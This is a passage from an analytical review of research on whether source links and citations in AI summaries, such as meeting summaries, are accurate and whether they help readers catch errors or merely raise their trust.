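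The incorrect links came largely from hallucinations in the summaries. Some may still have been useful, because a link from a false claim to the passage that contradicts it can help a reader spot the error. A count of correct links can therefore understate how well the links expose errors, but it can also overstate this because it includes links from correct claims, which have no errors to expose.

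Results from larger tests are less favourable. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that the citations of four AI search engines fully supported only 51.5% of the content the engines generated. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study of medical answers, in which Wu and colleagues found that about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search still lacked support from the cited sources.

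Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models 222 invented clinical questions, along with relevant sections of official guidelines, and asked for a supporting quote after every claim. Most of the models attached a genuine quote to more than 90% of their claims. A separate AI judge then saw only each claim and its quotes, much like a reader who opens a link but doesn't read further. The judge found that the quotes fully supported 78.3% of the claims from GPT-5 mini, the best performer, 75.6% of those from GPT-5.4, and 37.1% of those from Claude Opus 5, although 98.0% of Claude Opus 5's claims had a genuine quote.

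Nearly all of Claude Opus 5's remaining claims had partial support, so a reader would usually find relevant text with some detail missing. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections again for better quotes, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. The model had mostly made claims that the guidelines supported but quoted too little text to show it. A toolmaker could add a similar search for better quotes after the model writes and cites its summary. Smaller models had more basic problems. Only 69.0% of the quotes from Claude Haiku 4.5 passed the check against the source.

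AI judges can overestimate how well citations support claims. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims with their citations and agreed with an AI judge 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher did not. Zhang and colleagues validated their judge against human ratings, but automatic scores of this kind are still more likely to be too high than too low.

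Accuracy is lower when a model has to cite moments in a recording. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people check the timestamps models gave while answering questions about video and audio. On one set of ten questions, Gemini 3 Pro cited something for 76.8% of the sentences that needed it, and its citations scored 61.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. On a second set, which relied more on charts and other visual material, those figures fell to 59.7% and 24.8, even though the model answered 86% of the questions correctly. Meeting tools that work from a transcript avoid part of this problem, because each turn already has a timestamp the model can copy.

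The larger current models nearly always link to something relevant in written sources, but the linked text fully supports the claim in only about a third to four-fifths of cases. None of these figures comes from a commercial meeting tool. Links in meeting summaries may well be worse, because speakers often spread a decision over several turns, whereas a guideline can state a recommendation in one sentence.

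### How links fail

The most obvious failure is a link to the wrong passage. One cause listed in *Attributable by Construction* is that the software finds the right words in the wrong place. This is likely to be common in meetings, where "Yes, let's do that" may occur five times in an hour, each time about a different proposal. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports that models are also better at identifying the right document than the right lines within it, so a tool that searches several meetings may open the correct transcript at an unhelpful point. Readers can usually tell when a link is completely wrong, so this failure probably wastes their time more often than it misleads them.

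Links that show only part of the evidence are harder to notice. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype for checking summaries of sworn testimony, which resembles other conversations in its long exchanges of questions and answers. In the paper's example, the summary gives the value of a life insurance policy as $10 million, but the linked testimony contains the amount without mentioning life insurance. The prototype rates this citation as accurate but "insufficient", a distinction that a right-or-wrong score would not show. A reader who sees the same number in both places may not notice that the linked testimony doesn't support the rest of the claim.

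A link can also lead to the right passage without the context that gives it meaning. Suppose the summary correctly gives Wednesday as Priya's deadline and links to "Then let's say Wednesday". A reader can't tell from that line what will happen on Wednesday or who will do it. Hirsch and colleagues measured this problem by hand in a small sample of facts from summaries of news articles, after rewriting each fact so that it made sense alone. The full source articles supported 91.5% of the facts, but the short passages that LAQuer selected supported only 39.0%. The passages often left out the wider subject, such as the Supreme Court in a story about a nominee's confirmation hearings. LAQuer did cut the text that a reader had to check from about 1,700 words to 32, not counting common words such as "the". A show-context feature would restore some of the missing context.

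The evidence for a claim can also be scattered across the transcript. If Priya and Tom had moved the deadline again at minute forty, the claim would need links to both places. Click-to-inspect shows only one source sentence for each summary sentence, even when that sentence draws on several. Guan tested facts whose evidence came from at least two news articles. Guan's system found 64% of the relevant sources, compared with 38% for an earlier system that also selects passages first. Without the step that groups equivalent claims, Guan's system found only 31%.

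Grouping works for facts that several sources repeat, but a changed deadline contradicts the earlier one. Guan's system also looks for contradictions, and its summaries reported both sides of 61% of the conflicts between news articles, compared with 18% for a model that cited as it wrote. The system would still need adapting for meetings. When two newspapers disagree about a death toll, a summary should report both figures, but Priya's second date replaces her first. A summary that presented Friday and Wednesday as rival accounts would still leave the legal team unsure when to expect the draft.

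## Experiments on whether source passages help people catch errors

Even an accurate source link prevents a mistake only if a reader uses it to reject a false claim. To test this directly, researchers would plant errors such as Priya's Friday deadline in meeting summaries, give source links to half of the readers, and compare the two groups' error detection rates and false alarms. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

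The closest studies of meetings had other aims. For *MeetMap* (2025), ten pairs of people met online, and in the baseline condition they used the note-taker Otter.ai, which lets users click on the summary to reach the transcript. The researchers measured participants' mental workload and asked how they perceived and used the AI's output. Asthana and colleagues had seven information workers try their meeting prototype to find out how useful it was. *MeetSumAid* describes a mobile tool for inspecting and correcting meeting summaries. Twenty participants rated it as more reliable than ordinary AI summarisers, but this rating measures trust rather than error detection.

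Researchers can plant errors in AI output to study whether people catch them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) did so in the plans that an AI writing assistant drew up before drafting a document, to test whether prompting people to stop and think reduced over-reliance. The best evidence on source passages comes from four experiments with medical records, science articles and short reasoning problems, only one of which included conversation transcripts.

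### Readers of medical notes

Kambhamettu and colleagues tested their phrase-level links on 21 people with a median age of 60, most of them from a university's council of patients and families. One person didn't finish, which left 20. Participants used an AI summary to answer questions about a doctor's note. For half of the questions, hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. For the other half, the summary had no links.

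In the first round, every summary contained a real GPT-4 error. Some errors contradicted the note, and others claimed more than the note did. In one of the paper's illustrations, the summary says the doctor requested tests to monitor blood pressure, but the note describes the patient's hypertension as stable. A link connects the false phrase to the line that contradicts it, so a reader who hovers over the phrase sees both at once.

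Participants answered 70% of these questions correctly with links (28 of 40) and 12.5% without (5 of 40). Each person answered two questions of each kind. The average time per question was 1.8 minutes with links and 2.9 without. Lucky guesses can't explain the scores, because each question had five options and participants had to select all the correct ones and no others, so a random guess had about a 3% chance of being right.

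Most participants without links gave a wrong answer, although almost three minutes was enough to read one of these short notes from start to finish. Perhaps they found a plausible answer in the summary and stopped looking.

Confidence did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Readers who were mostly wrong felt about as sure of their answers as readers who were mostly right, so a survey of confidence would not have shown that the links helped.

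For the second round, medical experts had checked the summaries and links, and the researchers told participants so. Correct answers rose from 75% (30 of 40) without links to 90% (36 of 40) with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants again answered faster with links. The links did no visible harm when the summary was right, although the experiment didn't directly measure false alarms.

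The jump from 12.5% to 70% probably overstates how much links would help in ordinary reading. The researchers designed the questions so that a correct answer required noticing where the summary and the note disagreed. A question about blood pressure directs the reader to the phrase about blood pressure, and the link then leads to the source passage. Someone reading a meeting summary has no such question to show them which claims to check. The score is also not quite an error detection rate, since a participant could find the right answer in the note without realising that the summary was wrong. With 20 people and four faulty summaries, one unusually easy or hard question could also shift the result noticeably.

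At the end of the session, participants read one of their own medical notes with no questions to answer. They liked the links, but mostly used them to find their way around the note or to understand its language. Two people followed links in both directions, largely to check whether the summary was accurate.

### Passages, full articles and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared three kinds of evidence. They recruited 162 people online to judge answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each article had five answers, covering the study's location, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. The AI's original answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones as well, such as giving Alberta as the location of a study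 in Scotland. On average, 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong.

Participants could click a button beside each answer to see the evidence. For one group of 54, the button opened the whole article. Another 54 saw three paragraphs that a standard search method had picked because they shared words with the answer and its heading. The remaining 54 saw an AI-written explanation of why the answer was right.

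Overall accuracy was similar in all three groups, and the small differences could be due to chance. But accuracy combines missed errors with false alarms. Irons and colleagues also report acceptance, the share of all answers that participants marked as correct. Together, the two figures make it possible to separate the mistakes. Let *d* be the error detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Since 70% of the answers were right and 30% were wrong:

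accuracy = 0.7 × (1 − *f*) + 0.3 × *d*

acceptance = 0.7 × (1 − *f*) + 0.3 × (1 − *d*)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes *f*, and adding them removes *d*:

*d* = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

*f* = 1 − (accuracy + acceptance − 0.3) / 1.4

For the people with the full article, *d* = (0.857 − 0.715 + 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.74 and *f* = 1 − (0.857 + 0.715 − 0.3) / 1.4 = 0.09. The last two rows of the table give *d* and *f* for all three groups.

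| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Acceptance | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Error detection rate (derived) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| False alarm rate (derived) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The derived rates are approximate, because 30% is an average and the researchers excluded some responses. The rates are consistent with a test that Irons and colleagues ran on only the wrong answers, where people with the AI explanation did significantly worse than people with the article or the passages.

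If 30 of every 100 answers were wrong, readers of the explanations would miss about 18 of the errors, compared with eight for readers of the full article and six for readers of the passages. But the passages did not clearly make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Compared with the full article, they raised detection by about seven percentage points and false alarms by about the same amount, which looks more like general suspicion than better judgement. The passages' clear advantage was speed, with participants needing 28% less time per correct judgement than with the full article, at about the same accuracy and with a lower reported workload.

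The experiment had no condition in which people judged answers without evidence, so it can't measure how much better they judge answers with a passage than without one. That is the comparison that matters most for a toolmaker deciding whether to add links.

The explanations also raised trust in the AI that gave the answers. On a seven-point scale, participants who read them rated their trust in that AI at 5.4 on average, compared with 4.1 for those who read the full article and 4.3 for those who read the passages. Yet they trusted the explanations themselves no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages. A second AI's approval seems to have made people trust the first AI more. Across all participants, those who trusted the answering AI more also accepted more of its answers (a correlation of 0.57), while trust in the evidence had almost no relation to acceptance (0.06).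 Irons and colleagues suggest a loop in which people accept more answers, conclude that the AI is accurate, and then check less carefully. Participants rated their trust only after finishing the task, so it isn't clear from the correlation which came first. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgements, even though one caught roughly half as many errors as the others.

The explanations were a hard test because the researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, right or wrong. (For some of the wrong answers, it explained the error instead.) But they had told participants to expect a different AI's view on whether the answer was correct. People might catch many more errors with an AI instructed to look for faults. Still, the experiment resembles tools that explain why a passage supports a summary, such as Hyprnote's, except that Hyprnote also displays the quote.

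The kind of evidence hardly affected accuracy on short facts, such as the study's location, but it mattered more for answers that combined information from a longer stretch of text, such as a list of threats or a main finding. On these answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with the passages, although that gap could be chance. People with the passages accepted fewer of these answers than people with the article, and Irons and colleagues speculate that people reject an answer when three paragraphs aren't enough to confirm it. Similarly, a reader of a meeting summary who sees only one of the turns behind a decision may doubt a claim that is true. The researchers had not planned the comparison between types of answer, so it needs repeating.

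Irons and colleagues also excluded a participant's responses to an article if the participant had never opened the full text or, in the other two groups, had opened the evidence for fewer than four of the five answers. The results therefore describe how evidence affects people who look at it.

### Highlights that made wrong answers convincing

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, found that pointing people to the source can make them worse at catching errors. In their method, Highlighted Chain of Thought, a language model repeats the question with the key facts highlighted, then writes out its reasoning with the same facts highlighted in matching colours. The highlights work like source links, except that the source is the question itself, which may include a long passage.

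The researchers asked 63 students to judge ten answers each, with up to two minutes per answer. The questions were arithmetic word problems and reading comprehension. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and the others saw the same answers without them.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
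| Right answers that students accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers that students rejected (error detection rate) | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students with highlights were faster and raised fewer false alarms, but they missed 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for students without highlights. One of the wrong answers they missed was about an American football game. The passage reports that the kicker Garrett Hartley made field goals of 46 and 19 yards in the fourth quarter, and two sentences later that he ended the game with another from 37 yards. Asked how many he kicked in that quarter, the model highlighted the first two and answered "two". The highlighted text was accurate but left out the third field goal, which appeared later in the passage. A link from the Friday claim to Priya's first line has the same flaw.

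In another example, the model used the right numbers but left out a step. A festival costs 420, a youth club will pay 84 of that, and Arash already has 90. The model calculated the club's share but didn't subtract it, so it answered that Arash still needed 330 instead of 246. The highlights showed where the numbers came from, but not that the subtraction was missing.

Scores varied widely, with spreads of 20 to 30 percentage points around the averages. If these are standard deviations between students, and the groups were about equal in size, chance would not easily produce the fall in error detection, but it could easily produce the gain on right answers. The scoring may also exaggerate the fall. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded the student's judgment as "incorrect", reasoning that someone who can't verify an answer in two minutes probably doubts it. Running out of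 time on a wrong answer therefore counted as catching the error. Students without highlights were slower and so probably ran out of time more often, which would inflate their detection rate, though it is unclear how much of the gap this explains.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights should still help overall, because models are right far more often than the half-and-half mix in the experiment. They estimate a person's overall accuracy with this formula:

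*P* = *M*_c × *H*_c + (1 − *M*_c) × *H*_i

*P* is the share of all answers that the person judges correctly, and *M*_c is the share that the model gets right. *H*_c is the person's accuracy on right answers, and *H*_i is their accuracy on wrong ones, which is the error detection rate. The formula weights *H*_c by the share of answers that are right and *H*_i by the share that are wrong.

Some invented numbers show what the formula can hide. Suppose meeting summaries contain 100 claims, 90 of them right. Without links, readers accept 80% of the right claims and reject 70% of the wrong ones:

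*P* = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.79

With links, they accept 90% of the right claims but reject only 40% of the wrong ones:

*P* = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85

Overall accuracy rises by six percentage points, but readers miss six errors instead of three. They also wrongly reject nine fewer correct claims, which saves them time, but that may not be worth it if one of the extra missed errors is a drug dose. When errors are rare, people can score high on overall accuracy without checking. Someone who accepted all 100 claims without reading them would score 90%, higher than either group.

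Given the students' actual scores, highlights raise *P* whenever the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Across 17 sets of problems, Nguyen and colleagues estimate an average gain of 3.3 percentage points. Part of that gain comes from the highlighting method making the models themselves more accurate, rather than from people's judgement.

### Showing readers what is missing

Links from a summary to its source can't reveal anything the summary left out entirely, so *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the source. An AI judge gives every sentence or turn in the source two scores between 0 and 1, one for importance and one for how likely the summary is to have left it out. CARE flags the passage if both scores reach their thresholds. It also flags summary sentences that seem unsupported.

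In one example, the source is a medical visit with 38 turns, and the thresholds are 0.15 for importance and 0.05 for being left out. CARE flags the doctor's remark "so, no vision problems" because it scores 0.5 for importance and 1.0 for being left out. CARE flags six turns in all, so the reader can check those instead of all 38. The six include both real omissions, and the other four are false alarms.

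The researchers set CARE's thresholds on sample documents so that, on average, no more than 15% of the omissions in similar documents should go unflagged, with 95% confidence. GPT-5 decided what counted as an omission, using a human-written summary as a guide. To meet the target, CARE has to flag much of the source: 29% in transcripts of medical visits and 62% in hospital records. A reader of the hospital records would therefore save little reading.

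Three clinicians tried an earlier version in 75 reviews, 30 based on transcripts of medical visits and 45 on hospital records. They highlighted important content that the summary had left out, then edited the summary. The software displayed CARE's flags in 37 reviews chosen at random. In those, 79.0% of omissions came to the reviewer's attention, compared with 50.4% in the other 38. Reviews took just over 11 minutes with or without the flags.

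The 79.0% includes every omission that CARE flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The paper's figures allow a fuller breakdown, with the first and third rows calculated by subtraction.

| Share of omissions | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by CARE and highlighted by the clinician | – | 38.0% |
| Highlighted by the clinician only | 50.4% | 22.3% |
| Flagged by CARE only | – | 18.7% |
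| Total | 50.4% | 79.0% |

The clinicians themselves highlighted 60.3% of the omissions when they had flags (38.0% plus 22.3%). That is 9.9 percentage points more than without flags, a gain that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The other 18.7 points of the improvement come from omissions that CARE flagged and the clinician didn't highlight. Some clinicians may have overlooked these flags or disagreed with them, and others may have seen no need to highlight a sentence that was already in colour. The researchers didn't record whether clinicians accepted or rejected each flag, so it's unclear how often each of these happened.

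The flags also didn't clearly lead to better summaries. In a GPT-5 check of 70 edited summaries, editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. Clinicians corrected or removed 56% of the unsupported sentences when they had flags and 47% when they didn't, but they edited flagged and unflagged sentences at similar rates, so the flags don't explain the difference.

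False alarms were common. Reviewers saw about 25 omission flags per document, and only 17.7% of them were real omissions by GPT-5's standard. The figure for the clinicians' own highlights was no higher, at 15.2%. The three doctors and the AI agreed so little on what a summary should have included that the reference standard is probably part of the problem, as it was in the audits of AI scribes. Without flags, one clinician found 20% of the omissions, while the other two found 63% and 70%. All three were co-authors of the paper and knew what the tool was meant to do. Bedi and colleagues describe the study as preliminary.

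### Why the results differ

Irons and colleagues explain their results with earlier research on automation, which found that software that gathers information for people tends to help them, while software that also recommends a decision makes them less attentive and worse at noticing its mistakes. In their experiment, the passages left readers to make the judgement themselves, as did the links in Traceable Text, while the AI explanation already included a judgement.

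Highlighted Chain of Thought fits this division less neatly. Its highlights came with no recommendation and pointed to genuine text, yet they made errors harder to catch. One possible reason is that the model that wrote each answer also chose which facts to highlight, so a fact it had overlooked was likely to stay unmarked. By contrast, a search method picked the paragraphs in the CSIRO experiment, and a separate step matched the finished summary to the note in Traceable Text. If this explanation is right, links that a tool adds after writing the summary should expose more errors than links that the model generates as it writes. No experiment has compared the two with human readers.

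CARE's flags also give readers a verdict, in the form of a warning. A reader who believes a mistaken warning checks a passage that needed no attention, whereas believing a mistaken reassurance lets an error through. Readers may still rely too much on warnings and stop examining whatever the software leaves unflagged, but the clinicians in Bedi's study continued to find omissions that CARE had missed.

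The experiments also differed in how strongly they prompted people to check. Kambhamettu and colleagues asked questions that led straight to the errors and found by far the largest benefit. The CSIRO participants and the students had to give a verdict on every answer, and the clinicians were told to look for omissions. People reading a meeting summary at work usually have no such task. Suppose opening a link raises a reader's chance of catching an error from 10% to 70%, but readers open the relevant link only one time in ten. The average detection rate would then rise from 10% to 16% (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 70%).

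A single passage exposes some errors much more easily than others. Nothing in an article about Scotland supports "Alberta", so almost any relevant paragraph shows that the answer is wrong. The model that miscounted Hartley's field goals had real evidence for its answer and lacked only the sentence that changed it. Errors in meeting summaries are often like this miscount, because people make proposals, attach conditions and change their minds within a few turns. Readers checking Priya's deadline would therefore probably behave more like the students who trusted the highlights than the CSIRO participants who rejected invented answers, unless the link also shows what Tom and Priya said next.

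## Experiments on what citations do to trust and reliance

A link can affect readers who never open it. Someone in the legal team who sees "(00:12:04)" beside the Friday deadline may take the timestamp as a sign that the tool got the date from the meeting, and not check it. Most readers probably don't open most links. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), users clicked on references most often in ChatGPT, and even there only about 12% of the time. Experiments on this effect mostly use chatbot or search answers with links to web pages, and their results seem to conflict. In some, links raised trust even when they didn't lead to anything useful, while in another they made people accept fewer wrong answers.

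### Trust as not monitoring

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) builds on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. A customer who doesn't trust a mechanic, for example, might stay and watch. This idea is useful because researchers can observe checking but can only ask about trust. For citations, it predicts that people who check an answer trust it less than people who don't. The researchers also expected that being able to check would raise trust, even among people who never did, partly because a link suggests that someone else endorses the answer.

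In March 2024, 303 people each asked ten questions on any subject through a website that passed them to ChatGPT. Answers were at most three sentences long. Depending on their group, participants saw no citations, one or five. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 87 got random ones, which came from other participants' questions. The other 110 got "valid" citations, which were the top Google results for the text of the finished answer, so ChatGPT hadn't necessarily used those pages. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

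Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase from none to one was statistically significant, but the difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. In a regression that controlled for age, education, politics and other traits, a citation raised trust by 0.394 points, less 0.268 if the citation was random. On the usual reading, a random citation therefore still raised trust by 0.126 points compared with none. Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raised trust even when they were random, but they report no direct test of the 0.126-point difference, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the two estimates used to calculate it (standard errors of about 0.09 each).

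The uncertainty is also larger than the paper reports, because its regression treats about 3,000 ratings as independent when each person gave ten. Some people rate everything generously, so ten ratings from one person carry less information than one rating each from ten people. The standard correction multiplies the standard errors by √(1 + 9ρ), where ρ is the correlation between ratings from the same person. The paper doesn't give ρ, but if it were 0.3, the standard errors would nearly double. The benefit of a citation would then be about 2.3 standard errors from zero, just past the usual threshold of two. The penalty for random citations would be only 1.6 standard errors from zero, so it could be due to chance.

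A much larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), provides firmer evidence. It showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI answers to nine searches, on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules. One group saw the answers with reference links and another saw the same text without them. Links raised both trust and willingness to share the answer with a friend, but the effect varied by topic and was statistically clear for only three of the nine searches. For seven of the searches, some people saw a version in which the researchers had replaced one good reference with a broken, irrelevant or invented one. (Google's own references for the other two already included invented ones.) The bad references made no detectable difference to trust. However, each altered answer had only one bad reference, so a reader who tried a different link would have found nothing wrong.

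### Why people who checked trusted less

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants "checked" a citation by moving the mouse over its number, which displayed the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, and they gave those answers lower trust ratings on average. The theory predicts this result, but other explanations would also account for it.

Readers may check a citation because they already doubt the answer, or checking may cause the doubt, for instance when an answer about the moon cites a page about tax. A third factor could also cause both, such as an odd answer, which prompts checking and gets a low rating, or a suspicious reader, who checks more and rates everything lower. Participants chose whether to check and rated each answer only once, after they'd had the chance to check, so we can't tell whether their trust was already low or fell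 when they saw the cited page's address. An experiment could test whether checking lowers trust by telling randomly chosen participants to check.

Two further results are inconclusive. When participants had checked a random citation, they rated their trust in the answer at 7.55 on average, about the same as for answers with no citations. Perhaps seeing an irrelevant address cancelled the benefit of the citation, or perhaps the people who checked were already doubtful. Those people also didn't rate the chatbot's next answers any lower, so if they noticed the problem, any loss of trust didn't last.

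Li and Aral found the opposite. People who trusted the AI more also clicked more, although they spent less time on each answer. The count includes clicks by people who had no links to open, so it measures checking only loosely. Still, people may open a link because the subject interests them, and a toolmaker can't conclude from many clicks on source links that users distrust the summaries.

### When sources made people accept fewer wrong answers

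Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured both what people thought of an answer and what they did with it. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT's help while thinking aloud. One participant had to work out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer until they checked the sources and noticed the mistake. Across all sessions, there were 11 cases in which participants reached the right answer even though ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and they had checked sources in seven of them. In four other cases, they checked sources and still agreed with a wrong answer.

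In the main experiment, 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. A fictional AI called Theta suggested an answer to each question. Participants didn't know that half of its suggestions were wrong. Some suggestions came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three clickable sources, and some with both or neither. Disagreeing with Theta meant catching an error if it was wrong and raising a false alarm if it was right.

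| What came with Theta's answer | Error detection rate | False alarm rate | Participants' confidence when Theta was wrong (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | 4.92 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 5.43 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | 5.47 |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 5.61 |

Explanations made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Sources alone raised the error detection rate by ten percentage points and lowered false alarms by six. The fall in false alarms could by itself be chance, but the analysis clearly showed that sources affected how people judged right and wrong answers differently. That is better than making people more suspicious of every answer, which would have increased false alarms too.

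Participants with sources still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. An entry in a meeting summary usually includes supporting detail, so it is more like Theta's answers with explanations than its bare answers. For answers with explanations, adding sources raised the detection rate only from 17.2% to 23.1%.

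Participants also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent). Three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions. In one, Theta wrongly answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans lived in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. The contradictions arose by accident, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

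### Why the two results differ

One reason for the more favourable result is the quality of the sources. Kim and colleagues took theirs from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found them real, relevant and mostly accurate. When Theta was wrong, a participant who opened a source had a good chance of finding the right answer. In the other experiment, 44% of the participants given citations got random ones. The rest got pages found by searching Google for the answer's words, which seems more likely to turn up pages that agree with a mistake than pages that correct it.

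The tasks also differed. Theta's users had to commit to an answer, and half of its suggestions were wrong. Ding and colleagues let people ask whatever they liked and didn't separate ChatGPT's right answers from its wrong ones, so their results can't show how much of the extra trust was misplaced. Some of that trust was justified if most of the answers were right.

The choice of measure probably matters most, because the two studies agree on questionnaire results. When Theta was wrong, adding sources to a bare answer raised participants' confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43, and their rating of how well Theta had justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90. These same participants accepted fewer of Theta's wrong answers, although the questionnaire alone would have suggested that sources made people more gullible.

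### Unopened and opened links

These results make sense if a link's effect depends on whether people open it. Unopened, it serves as a sign of reliability and reassures people equally whether or not the passage behind it supports the claim. Once people open it, they can treat the passage as evidence, and the effect depends on what the passage contains. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise chatbots in real conversations, draws a similar contrast from earlier experiments: access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can raise trust even when the support is weak.

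None of these experiments separated the two effects, which would require randomly assigning readers to a summary without links, one with links that don't open, or one with the source passages already displayed. Ding and colleagues mostly measured the effect of unopened links, since participants left about 90% of the cited answers unchecked, and checking showed only an address. Li and Aral gave people working links, but their comparison combines those who opened them with those who didn't. The CSIRO experiment described earlier came closest to testing opened evidence alone, because it excluded people who rarely looked at it. The remaining participants trusted the AI about as much with short passages as with full articles.

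*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) is the purest test of unopened sources. The study was carried out partly at Meta, which has its own chatbot. In June 2025, 5,151 American chatbot users each saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Half of the versions were wrong, such as one that advised watering a snake plant every day. Some answers had source icons below them, some had source icons plus a phrase in the text such as "Plant experts agree", some had a label or percentage for the chatbot's confidence, and some had none of these. Participants couldn't open the sources from a screenshot, so the icons could only serve as a sign that the answer had sources.

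Answers with source icons scored highest for perceived accuracy, at 3.79 out of 5, but no two versions of the answers differed clearly once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. People trusted answers with source icons more than answers with a confidence percentage, by about 0.16 of a standard deviation. Citations increased trust by a similar amount in the experiment by Ding and colleagues (0.394 points, when ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 2.3). An unopened link may therefore have a real but small effect on trust, at least among people rating answers for a study.

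Participants also hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, rating their accuracy 3.78 and 3.63 on average. After the researchers told them whether the answer was correct, trust in right and wrong answers moved almost two standard deviations apart, a far larger change than any sign of reliability produced. At that point, the icons and confidence labels made no detectable difference.

Warren and colleagues also asked people how they verify what chatbots tell them. In a survey of 1,000 American users, 94.7% said they verified some answers but not all, and 1.4% said they verified every one. Their most common methods were searching online and reviewing the AI's sources. People tend to overstate such habits, and the eight users the researchers interviewed gave more mixed answers. One said a link made "it seem like they actually went in and did research", treating the link itself as a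 sign of research. Another expected to skip the link when in a rush. Interviewees preferred to see an excerpt from the source, which would give them evidence without a click. All eight were under 30, so their views may not be typical.

Data on clicks offer a rough way to separate the two effects. When Theta was wrong, participants rejected 37.0% of its answers if they had opened a source, 24.2% if they had sources but opened none, and 19.5% if they had no sources. The 37.0% probably overstates the effect of opening a source, because people who clicked may have been more careful or more doubtful about that particular answer. The rate for people who opened none of their sources was slightly higher than for people without sources, though the difference could be chance. It should have been lower if unopened links lulled people into accepting answers. This doesn't rule out a lulling effect, because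 many people who left the links unopened may have already known the answer.

Opening a link can also lead people to reject something true. Sohn, Hong and Park's *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* reports a pilot study in which participants could press "View Source" before accepting or rejecting a chatbot's answer. Those who pressed it accepted 58% of the answers with a relevant source and 16% of those with an unrelated one. Half of the answers with each kind of source were right, so people who saw an unrelated source must have rejected many right answers. In a meeting tool, people could likewise reject a correct deadline because it links to the wrong timestamp.

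However, the pilot had only six participants, and its figures are hard to reconcile. Its averages imply that people who did not press the button accepted about 99% of the answers with an unrelated source and 62% of those with a relevant one. They hadn't seen either source, so the two rates should have been similar.

### What carries over to a meeting summary

A web citation can gain credibility from the page's publisher. Theta's sources for the question about Brazil included the CIA's World Factbook, and a reader who saw that name in the address might trust the answer more. A timestamp has no such authority because it links to the same meeting that the AI summarised. Meeting links might therefore reassure people less than web citations do, although a timestamp may still suggest that the tool found the exact moment when somebody said the words. No experiment has compared the two kinds of link.

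Bad links are harder to spot in a meeting summary than in an answer that cites web pages. Readers can often tell from a web address that a page is irrelevant without opening it, which may be why random citations earned less trust than valid ones. The timestamp "00:12:04" looks just as plausible as "00:41:30", and a reader can't tell which is right without opening the transcript. But once opened, a link in a meeting summary provides stronger evidence, because a web page may itself be wrong, while the recording is the best available evidence of what someone said. The transcript is nearly as good if the speech recognition worked.

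*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle et al., 2026) tested a setting closer to that of a summary linked to its transcript, since readers worked from a small, known set of sources. Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA edited AI-written drafts about four papers on Mars exploration, and could question a chatbot about the papers. In one version of the software, clicking a highlighted sentence in the chatbot's answer showed the source text word for word, much as a source link does. The other version split each answer into claims and matched them to claims in the papers. It also listed, in red, relevant claims that the answer had left out.

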